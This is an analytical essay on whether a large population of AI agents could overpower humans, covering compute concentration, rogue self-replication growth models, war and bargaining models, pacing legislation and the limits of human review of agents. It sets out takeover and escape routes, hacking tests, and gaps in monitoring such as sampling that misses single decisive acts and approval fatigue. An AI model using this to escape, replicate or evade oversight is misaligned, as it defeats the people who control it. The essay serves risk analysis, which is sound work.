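Epoch AI's figures indicate roughly how concentrated AI hardware is. At the end of 2025, the world probably had AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s in operation. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 H100 equivalents, and xAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 550,000 more. Together, these two locations held nearly 7% of the world's total. Thirty-two sites the size of Project Rainier could hold all of it. Individual developers' hardware is even more concentrated, since Project Rainier may have held as much as half of Anthropic's computing power.

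The chips are concentrated politically as well. According to Stewart, 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10% in China. One government therefore has legal authority over most of the hardware on which a large AI population could run. (It might be reluctant to use that authority if it thought China would keep its own 10% switched on.)

It is much easier to find a data centre than to find out what it is running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, the five developers with the most compute, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and other kinds of AI such as social media recommendation systems. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, and roughly half of its computing for machine learning went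 to its cloud business, much of it serving outside customers. Ordering the five leading developers to stop their models would therefore leave more than half of the world's AI compute running.

Compute may become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples, have about 80% within five years. A shutdown would then be simpler because a government would need to contact only two companies. But most agents would run on a few models, so a correlated failure would also be much larger.

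People's ability to cut off individual copies also depends on how quickly the copies can spread. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI system could be expected to copy itself to every server it could reach. Stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. A single government could in principle try any of them at short notice, but the first two would also wreck systems that people need to live.

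Spreading to ordinary computers does little to support the argument from numbers, though, because they can't run frontier models at a useful speed. Most of a large AI population would have to run in big data centres, and Karnofsky accepts that shutting those down would reduce the population drastically. The remaining AIs might still be dangerous because of their knowledge or because they could multiply again, but they would no longer have the advantage of numbers. Losing that advantage would remove nearly all of the threat from Karnofsky's human-level systems, whereas a single superintelligent machine of the kind Bostrom describes would not be weakened much by losing most of its copies.

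People can probably defeat a large AI population that runs in known data centres if they act before it has anywhere else to go, but it is doubtful whether they would. In the Hugging Face attack, activity fell sharply as soon as a large number of agents stopped running, but that was days after the attack had begun. If AI systems were doing a tenth of the world's work, officials who shut them down over a false alarm would cause huge losses, and Karnofsky expects that the scale of the threat could remain ambiguous even when people could see AI systems gathering resources. RAND has tried to rehearse the decision in four exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they first had to work out what the attack meant.

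### Robots, factories and chips

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems at the headquarters design weapons and set up robots to manufacture military equipment. AI systems also break into computers around the world until they can disable or take over most of other people's equipment. Having many AI systems helps a great deal with the hacking but much less with producing military equipment.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, concludes that cyberattacks have rarely decided anything important between states so far mainly because there are too few human experts, and that AI will make cyberattacks more strategically important chiefly by relieving this shortage. This is about as close as the evidence comes to directly supporting the argument that AIs could overpower humans through numbers, because millions of expert AI copies would end the shortage.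 It would also end for defenders if they had trustworthy copies of their own.

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots operating in 2024, by the industry's own count, or one for every 770 workers worldwide. Most of them are arms fixed to the floor. Manufacturers shipped only ten to twenty thousand humanoid robots in 2025. The software is advancing faster than the hardware. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems can already control robots through real-world tasks and that armies are investing heavily in swarms of autonomous drones. They thought, however, that the best general models could not yet pilot drones on their own for days or weeks at a time.

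Running ten million more copies of a model doesn't add any robots to do physical work. The copies might design better robots or find a way to run a factory with fewer people, but people or machines would still have to mine the copper, pour the concrete and replace failed power supplies. Chips are an even tighter constraint. The most advanced ones come from a few factories that depend on specialized machines and materials from several countries, and a war that destroyed those factories would stop the AI population from growing.

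An AI population could run for some years on existing chips and salvaged parts, so it wouldn't need to take over a complete industrial economy immediately. It would need enough robots, or enough obedient people, to keep some power stations and data centres going while it built the rest. Nobody seems to have worked out how small such an economy could be, but it would surely be far larger than today's robots could run by themselves.

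Before a conflict, AI systems can get around their lack of bodies by paying people, who needn't know whom they are working for. This depends on people's willingness to cooperate, which an open attack would put at risk just when the AI systems needed the labour most. They would therefore need to have enough robots, or human allies who stayed loyal, before attacking. Karnofsky expects companies to build large numbers of robots anyway because they will be profitable, and AI systems could arrange for some to contain hidden ways of taking control. If he is right, the danger comes well after the first human-level AI, when robots are common and people are used to letting AI systems run them.

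### What numbers are worth in a fight

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of battle during the First World War. Suppose A soldiers fight B soldiers, and everyone can shoot at any enemy. If a and b are the number of enemies that one soldier on each side puts out of action per hour, the two sides shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, so side A wins if

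aA² > bB²

The smaller side in a battle has fewer people shooting, and each of its soldiers receives more of the enemy's fire. Fighting strength is therefore quality multiplied by the square of numbers, a relationship called the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones to the end, they win with about 866 left (the square root of 1,000² − 500²). A side outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers 100 times as effective to draw.

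Lanchester's square law, which multiplies each fighter's effectiveness by the square of their number, fits software badly. A data centre can run twice as many copies of an AI agent at half the speed. This halves each copy's effectiveness but quadruples the square of their number, so the formula gives the slower copies twice the fighting strength, although slowing them down would not make the group stronger. If the law did apply to AI agents, parity with the human population would be a very dangerous threshold, and a population ten times ours would be almost impossible to resist.

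Losses also work differently. Lanchester's soldiers fall one at a time, at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting. Deleting one copy of an AI model achieves almost nothing, because another can start within seconds, but cutting the power to a building stops every copy in it. If a million copies attacked one computer system, most would add little, because they would be trying what others had already tried.

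The square law might fit a battle between drone swarms fairly well. But A and B would then be numbers of drones, so a side with 100 million AI copies and 10,000 drones would have a force of 10,000.

### Cortés and the weight of numbers

Small forces have often beaten large ones. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out against the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, captured ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

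Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but that their advantage was not overwhelming. They knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that a fairly small AI system with a moderate advantage might take over the world. He warns that he is not a historian and had never heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing.

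Historians generally put more weight on factors the conquerors found there or brought by accident. *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a Macmillan history textbook, lists the Spaniards' boldness, guns and horses, but also the divisions within both empires. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, also from Macmillan's textbook material, says that smallpox helped Cortés take the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as much as military resources and strategy did.

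Cortés relied heavily on local allies to take Tenochtitlán. By Kokotajlo's own figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors at the final assault in 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up about 1% of their own army, and the two sides were close to equal in size. By Lanchester's law, a force with a thousandth of its enemy's troops, roughly what Cortés landed with, would have to be a million times as effective. Steel armour and a few cannons did not give the Spaniards that advantage. Cortés won by recruiting allies so that he never had to fight at those odds.

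The argument about disease is harder to settle. In replies to readers, Kokotajlo said that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. These are reasonable points, but Afonso was seizing ports, not trying to rule whole empires. And an empire that had lost half its people to an epidemic might still vastly outnumber a few hundred Spaniards, yet be unable to feed an army or agree on who commanded it.

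In all three cases the side with far more people lost, which counts against the idea that numbers decide such conflicts. The conquests are better precedents for a small group of AI systems with superior skills than for Karnofsky's huge population of AIs with ordinary skills. Large populations that live among the people who control them have also usually failed to overthrow them. Most slave revolts failed, even where enslaved people heavily outnumbered their owners, because the owners had the weapons and could call for outside help. The Haitian Revolution is the major exception.

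The conquests do support Karnofsky's point about human allies. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. In this scenario, the people with advisers win, and the advisers become the real rulers in the process. The AI systems wouldn't need their own bodies or factories, because their human allies would have them. They also wouldn't need to outnumber humans if they could find enough people who hated or feared other people more than they feared AI. Large numbers would still help them advise many people at once and keep control afterwards.

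### Why fight at all?

Even the winner of a war loses something, so a large AI population might prefer to make a deal. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib give the example of a war between humans and AI systems that would destroy 20% of the world's resources, with each side having an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average by fighting, so both would do better under any agreement that gives each of them more than that.

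More generally, if the AI systems win with probability p and war destroys a share d of the resources, they can expect p(1 − d) and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With d at 20%:

| AI systems' chance of winning | What they expect from war | What people expect from war | People's share in a deal that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 75% | 60% | 20% | 20–40% |
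| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 79% | 1% | 1–21% |

A larger AI population doesn't make war more likely in this model, because avoiding war always saves resources, so there is always a deal worth making. But it does make the terms worse for people. Once the AI systems are almost sure to win, people might have to accept a few per cent of the world's resources and whatever influence went with it. Peace on those terms could easily amount to disempowerment. Karnofsky is even more pessimistic about a compromise. If AI systems were able to defeat people completely, he would expect a world run entirely according to the AI systems' goals.

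Salib and Goldstein think current law makes it hard for humans and AI systems to reach even a decent deal. AI systems are property, and their owners will want to switch off or retrain any that have the wrong goals. The company gets the benefit of doing so, while everyone bears the risk that a powerful system will fight back. A system that expects this has a strong reason to attack first, and people who expect it to attack have a strong reason to act before it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein model all AI systems as one player, and argue in a footnote that millions of copies with identical goals are one decision-maker if they can coordinate.

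Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since the victims of a breach wouldn't be around to sue. But billions of ordinary contracts would create value that a war would destroy. People might give AI systems computing time in exchange for a cure for a cancer, or maintain the server farms while AI systems did work they cared about more. An AI system could benefit from this even if it were better than people at everything, as long as its time was more valuable in other work. Rights that only protected it from being switched off would do less good, because they would create no new wealth and people couldn't credibly promise to respect them forever.

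Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems would stop trading with people who had nothing left to offer. Trade would also stop if both sides depended on the same scarce resource, such as electricity, and keeping people alive used more of it than their work was worth. The number of AI systems matters because a population with copies to spare for low-value jobs has less reason to buy that work from people.

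Goldstein's paper on war gives the fullest set of reasons why the two sides might fight anyway. One is that they could disagree about who would win. If each put its own chances at 70% in the example above, each would insist on at least 56% of the resources, and no division could give both that much. AI abilities are hard to measure, and there has been no AI war to learn from. Estimating each side's chances is even harder if part of the AI population is hidden on other people's servers, because outsiders can't count those agents and the agents can't prove their numbers without revealing where they are.

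A rapidly changing balance of power is even more dangerous. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and the AI systems have a 10% chance of winning a war in the first and a 90% chance in the second. A war in the first period destroys 20% of the resources in both. If people fight in the first period, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AI systems will be strong enough in the second period to demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving people at most 0.28. Even if the AI systems let people have everything in the first period, people would get at most 1.28 in total. The AI systems could promise to be more generous later, but nothing would force them to keep that promise once they were stronger. People therefore do better to attack immediately, and AI systems that expect this may attack first.

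A population of AI copies that can multiply severalfold in a year might gain power at a speed human states rarely match, and Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities partly for this reason. He also notes that some of the agreements humans and AI systems would most want to negotiate would shift the balance of power between them. For example, letting people keep an off-switch would make the AI systems weaker, while letting AI systems improve themselves would make them stronger. A war could also be hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes tacitly agree to spare cities or stop at a border, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return.

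Rights to own property and hire people would give AI systems a legal way to acquire the headquarters that Karnofsky imagined them getting by deception. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful system used them to grow so strong that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. To try to prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and would require them to disclose how they use their compute. They also argue that rights would at worst postpone the conflict, because a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway. This reason is a strong assumption that comes from the model. If people could keep such systems under control for another ten years, giving them property in the meantime would be a serious mistake.

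*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the idea further and proposes an inalienable right for each AI system to own its weights and the compute it needs to exist, with trust built up in stages. AI systems with this right would have something to lose from a takeover, so they would help people suppress any system that attempted one, and could act faster than people can. They might well stop a single system with unusual aims. But if the system attempting the takeover were one of 50 million copies of the same model, the copies that people were counting on for help could have the same reasons to rebel, and people would already have given up the right to switch them off.

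## How a few AI agents could become many

A takeover could start from a small AI population. In the appendix to his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers a world in which people cautiously let human-level AI use only a tiny part of the available computing hardware. He thinks this world is in many ways more dangerous than one in which people have already created a huge number of AIs, because a single AI system that got loose could copy itself onto the remaining hardware and would have little competition for it.

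Karnofsky borrows an image from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is spare compute, meaning hardware that could run more AI copies but is idle or used for something else. The spark is one AI system that breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. The copies recruit some human allies, earn money and get more server space, until the allies are running a huge number of AIs on the copies' behalf. Safety researchers call this process rogue replication. Karnofsky suggests that it might look to outsiders like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

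The number of agents running today is therefore a poor guide to how many could be running a year after an escape. In early 2026 the number was probably in the millions or low tens of millions, while the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run up to 171 million frontier agents. Companies use most of the remaining hardware for other work, such as training models or recommending videos, but its owners can switch chips from recommending videos to running agents if somebody offers them more money.

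A loose agent also needs a copy of its own weights. If it runs on a model that anyone can download, it can easily get one. The weights of the best models are on their developers' servers, so the agent would first have to copy them out. Either way, it would then need hardware with enough memory to hold them. Kimi K2.6, with 500 gigabytes of weights, fits on a single server with eight H100 chips and leaves enough memory for about 30 agents with long histories. A frontier model might need several such servers. A hacked laptop falls far short of that, but a small company can rent that much hardware.

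### From 1,000 copies to 100 million

Loose copies can multiply if each earns more than its hardware costs, because the surplus pays for further copies. If they reinvest all of it,

doubling time = 0.69 × start-up cost ÷ (monthly earnings − monthly running cost)

If AI copies spend their whole surplus on making more copies, the number of months their population takes to double is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the start-up cost of a new copy, divided by the monthly surplus per copy. The start-up cost is what the copies have to spend on a new one before it earns anything. Suppose, using invented prices, that each copy earns $1,700 a month and rents its hardware for $1,000 a month, payable a month in advance. The surplus is $700, so the population doubles in about a month. If nobody will rent to the copies, and they have to buy hardware for $26,000 per copy and spend $200 a month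 on power, the surplus rises to $1,500, but the population takes about a year to double.

Going from 1,000 copies to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, which means 17 months for the copies that rent and 17 years for the ones that buy. (Starting from a single copy adds another ten doublings.) The same calculation shows when the population would run into the limits worked out earlier:

| Limit | Frontier agents | Doublings from 1,000 copies |
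|---|---|---|
| A hidden site drawing 10 megawatts | 11,000–56,000 | 3.5–6 |
| 1% of the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 330,000–1.7 million | 8–11 |
| All of those chips | 33–171 million | 15–17 |

A population that doubled every month would outgrow a single hidden site within six months and need 1% of those chips within a year. It could hardly reach 100 million, because it would then need at least 58% of the chips, and their owners would surely have noticed. The capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, a population of loose copies that doubled every year would have its share of the capacity fall by more than half each year.

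Growth could also speed up if AI workers improve the hardware that AI runs on, a feedback loop Shulman described on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Historically, the density of transistors on a chip rose about 35% a year, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose about 7%. Each doubling of the research workforce therefore came with four to five doublings of computing power. If AI copies did the research, some of that added computing power would run the extra researchers needed, and the rest would make each round of growth shorter than the last. Shulman added that any other input the AIs needed would eventually become a bottleneck. AI agents on the loose would reach that bottleneck early because they have no factory to build the chips they design. They could still write more efficient software, which Karnofsky expects AI systems to do.

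### What would stop the growth

People can stop the growth even if they miss most of the copies each month. If they found and shut down half of the copies every month, a population that would otherwise double monthly would stay the same size. If it would otherwise double yearly, shutting down 6% a month would be enough. Copies of one model probably hide in similar ways, so investigators who had learned to recognize one could look for the rest. But people might not start looking until the population is already large. Five unnoticed doublings would turn 1,000 copies into 32,000, and they might be spread over several countries.

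People disagree about whether sellers of computing power could cut off escaped AI agents. It might be hard to stop the agents from making money through crime, but they would have to spend that money on compute, and companies that sell large amounts of it can ask who the buyer is. But an ordinary person can rent a small server, so an agent with human skills presumably could too, and checking every small customer would take a lot of work. A population using a few hundred servers would look like a start-up, while one with a million copies would be much harder to disguise.

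Competition for chips is a less obvious limit on growth. When companies can freely run more copies of a model, they will keep adding them until the last one earns barely more than its hardware costs. Escaped copies doing the same work would also earn barely more than their hardware costs, so their numbers would grow slowly. If the surplus in the example fell from $700 to $10 a month, the population would take nearly six years to double. If a government instead allowed very few agents, their work would stay scarce and well paid and chips would stay cheap, so an agent that ignored the rules could grow quickly.

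Loose copies would also go out of date. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, which implies that an old model's work rapidly loses value. If the copies' earnings fell at that rate and their rent didn't, $1,700 a month would drop below $1,000 in less than three months. Cheaper hardware would offset part of the loss, and the copies might steal newer weights. They might also steal money, which wouldn't lose value as competing models improved. But a population that relied on honest work would probably have to grow fast, before its earnings fell too far, or it wouldn't grow at all.

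### What current models can do

An agent would need several abilities to start this process, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on the separate skills that replication requires. The best of them could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. Today's best models are far more capable than the ones tested.

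The AI Security Institute's most recent result concerns hacking, the ability Karnofsky worries about most in this scenario. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, cost would do little to stop a loose agent from making an attempt.

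The test favored the models in some ways. Their cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute warns that the results don't reflect what the public version can do. But testing without safeguards seems fair for rogue replication, because some safeguards run on the developer's servers and wouldn't come with a stolen copy. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem, because a rogue population of agents would have to avoid them for months.

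Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports success on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite. GPT-6 Astra probably couldn't have stolen a developer's weights if they were as well protected as the Elite targets, but it is far from certain that developers protect their weights that well. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The fixes are reassuring, but the number of issues is some reason to worry about how secure the systems were before.

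Breaking into a company also doesn't give an agent many chips, because most companies don't own hardware that can run a frontier model. The agent would have to get into a data centre or earn enough to rent space in one. There is little evidence that agents can earn a living by themselves. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office in 2025, and the shop lost money. Newer models can do some work that people pay for, such as the data-centre analysis in Epoch AI's tests, but Epoch's staff chose those tasks and gave them to the models. An agent supporting itself would have to find customers, get paid and keep its accounts open.

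The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence either way about whether agents could stay in operation, because the agents weren't trying to set up an independent base. An agent might start to multiply without aiming to. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an AI model might take extra compute simply because training has made it very aggressive about solving whatever problem it is given.

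Each ability helps only in combination with the others. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each of five necessary steps, it would complete all five about a third of the time. If many agents tried, at least one would probably succeed.

### Running fewer agents

Limiting the number of AI agents makes them easier to control. An economy that depends less on them can switch them off with less disruption. People also have more time to watch each agent, which makes an escape less likely, and there are fewer agents that might escape. But the chips that the additional agents would have used are then available to a rogue copy, or to a rival company or country that doesn't observe the limit.

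A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose the world's chips can run 100 million agents, each authorized agent has a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping in a given year, and an agent that escapes fills 2% of the spare capacity before people stop it. (These figures are invented too.)

| Authorized agents | Expected escapes a year | Rogue copies per escape | Expected rogue copies a year | Authorized agents per rogue copy in one escape |
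|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1.98 million | 198,000 | 0.5 |
| 50 million | 5 | 1 million | 5 million | 50 |
| 99 million | 9.9 | 20,000 | 198,000 | 4,950 |

The expected number of rogue copies is the same with 1 million authorized agents as with 99 million. With 99 million, about ten small escapes happen a year, and authorized agents outnumber the rogue copies in each by thousands to one. With 1 million, an escape happens about once in ten years, but the rogue copies then outnumber the authorized agents two to one. The expected number is highest between these extremes, where many agents could escape and their copies would have plenty of room to multiply. Cutting the number of authorized agents from 99 million to 50 million would increase the expected number of rogue copies 25-fold.

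The model overstates the risk from small populations in one respect, because it gives every agent the same chance of escaping. If closer supervision made each of the 1 million agents ten times less likely to escape, the expected number of rogue copies would fall to about 20,000 a year. The model also understates the risk from large populations, because it assumes that agents that haven't escaped side with humans. If all 99 million shared a hostile flaw in their weights, they would already be numerous and would not need spare compute to run more copies.

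Reducing the number of chips avoids the trade-off. If the world had enough hardware for only 2 million agents and authorized 1 million of them, an escaped agent that filled 2% of the spare capacity would have 20,000 copies. The authorized agents would outnumber them fifty to one. A limit on agents is therefore much safer if it comes with a limit on hardware, or at least with a way to monitor the unused hardware.

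### Whether the 2026 proposals would limit numbers

Most proposals that politicians and AI companies discussed in 2026 would slow the improvement of AI systems without limiting how many run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) defined "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

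His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five elements for legislation and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the plan, summarizes them. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Finally, models that passed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety. None of these elements would limit how many copies of an approved model a company may run.

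They would affect numbers indirectly. If testers block a model's release, no customer can run a copy of it, but companies can still use their chips to run older models. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. At the recent rate of growth, the capacity to run agents rises by about 6% in 14 days and 46% in 90. If human-level AI arrived a year later and chip production continued as before, its developers could run 4.6 times as many copies from the start. The delay might well be worthwhile if researchers used the year to make the systems trustworthy, but it would make Karnofsky's premise about numbers easier to satisfy.

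In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short even for its own purpose. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Anthropic's other measures are more directly relevant to rogue replication. It has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, and it keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

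The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the capacity to run agents would grow about tenfold in that time at the recent rate.

A California bill introduced in December comes closest to limiting the number of AI agents. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, the bill would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research and development, including running AI agents for that purpose. (The group supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors.) The cap would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained at least one very large model.

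SB 27 would restrict how many agents a company can assign to building better AI, which strongly affects how quickly AI improves, but not the total number it runs. A developer that doubled its compute could double its research agents, and it could use the compute barred from research to run more agents for customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill because he considers the situation urgent, though he says he would not have endorsed it a year earlier because he would have feared poor implementation. He also mentions SB 11, a separate California bill that would impose an outright moratorium.

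Measures aimed at chips would do more about spare compute. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills as ways to restrain China, including one on chip security. The version that members of Congress introduced in 2025 would have required exported AI chips to have a way to check their location. A government that knew the location of every large group of chips would have a much better chance of finding a rogue population, but it would still need to learn what the chips were running.

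## How many agents each human overseer must watch

Somebody has to spend time finding out what agents are doing, even when the agents run openly on their owners' chips. The capacity to run agents is growing severalfold a year, while the number of people who could watch them barely changes. If each person has too many agents to watch, agents could start working together, in the way Karnofsky imagined, before anyone noticed.

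### Agent-hours and reviewer-hours

Li and Bye's low estimate for the end of 2027 is 33 million frontier agents at once. Running nonstop, they would work

33,000,000 × 168 hours ≈ 5.5 billion agent-hours a week

If one million people, somewhat fewer than the number of lawyers in the United States, reviewed agents full time, they would supply 40 million hours of review a week. Each hour of review would have to cover about 139 agent-hours. Watching every agent continuously would take about 139 million reviewers.

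An hour of an agent's work can also take much longer than an hour to check. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes about 1,575 words a minute, and adults typically read about 240. A reviewer would need more than six and a half hours to read an hour of its output. The superintelligent copies in *AI 2027* write 500 words a second, so an hour of their output would take 125 hours to read.

| Agents running nonstop | Agent-hours per reviewer-hour | Hours of reading per reviewer-hour |
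|---|---|---|
| 33 million frontier agents | 139 | 910 |
| 171 million frontier agents | 718 | 4,700 |
| 1.9 billion cheaper agents | 7,980 | 52,000 |
| 1 million copies at the speed in *AI 2027* | 4.2 | 525 |

The million fast copies would be almost as hard to read as 33 million ordinary agents, although there are far fewer of them.

Besides full-time reviewers, whoever gives an agent a task can also watch it. If there were 33 million agents and 100 million knowledge workers each spent an hour of every working day watching them, each of those hours would have to cover only 11 agent-hours. But employers mostly buy agents to save staff time, so they may not want to pay for that hour.

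### How many agents people supervise now

The ratio is much lower today, even at a company that uses agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. These figures measure running time, not useful output. They also understate how thinly people spread their attention, since researchers don't watch agents all day. If they spent a quarter of the day watching agents, each hour of attention would cover about 12 agent-hours.

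Some people run far more agents than the average. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. Fitting that work into an eight-hour day would require seven or eight agents running at once.

These agents still need a good deal of help. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Someone overseeing eight agents on such tasks would have trouble leaving them alone.

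Many users leave agents alone for at least part of the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users of its coding tool, Claude Code, let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving every step.

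That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for dangerous behaviour, because people were mostly trying to get the job done. The most common reason for interrupting was to give missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Anthropic also looked at customers who build their own agents on its models. People appeared to have some involvement in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Oversight therefore seems to be thinnest where it is hardest to tell what an agent is doing. (Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers checked the work afterwards.)

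### Making attention go further

Reviewers who can't watch every session can check a random sample. If the aim is to measure how often agents misbehave, the sample hardly needs to grow as the number of agents does. About 9,500 sessions are enough to measure a cheating rate of around 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, whether agents ran a million sessions or a billion, as long as reviewers recognize cheating when they see it.

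Sampling is much worse at catching a particular act. Reviewers who check one agent-hour in 139 have a 0.7% chance of seeing a given harmful hour, and a 51% chance of seeing at least one out of 100. If they read each hour in full, they get through only one in 910, and the chance of seeing at least one out of 100 falls to 10%. A sample would probably catch a plot that required thousands of agents to misbehave for weeks, but would probably miss a single decisive act.

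Overseers can also review only the finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the self-driving vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight so people can review their finished code in the morning. If each result takes an agent about 35 hours to produce, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each can cover 139 agent-hours in an hour. Longer projects let reviewers cover more agent-hours without working any faster, although a larger result usually takes longer to check. But a good result can hide bad behaviour along the way. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file had freed up storage, as its user wanted. A reviewer who looked only at the free space would have been satisfied.

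Companies can also require a person's approval for the most consequential actions. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents took 100 actions an hour (an invented figure), the 139 agent-hours that each reviewer-hour has to cover would include about 111 irreversible actions, and the reviewer would have 32 seconds for each. With 171 million agents, the reviewer would have about 6 seconds. Companies could give reviewers more time by narrowing the definition of a consequential action, but more actions would then go through without review.

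Asking people to approve too many actions also makes them worse at judging those actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

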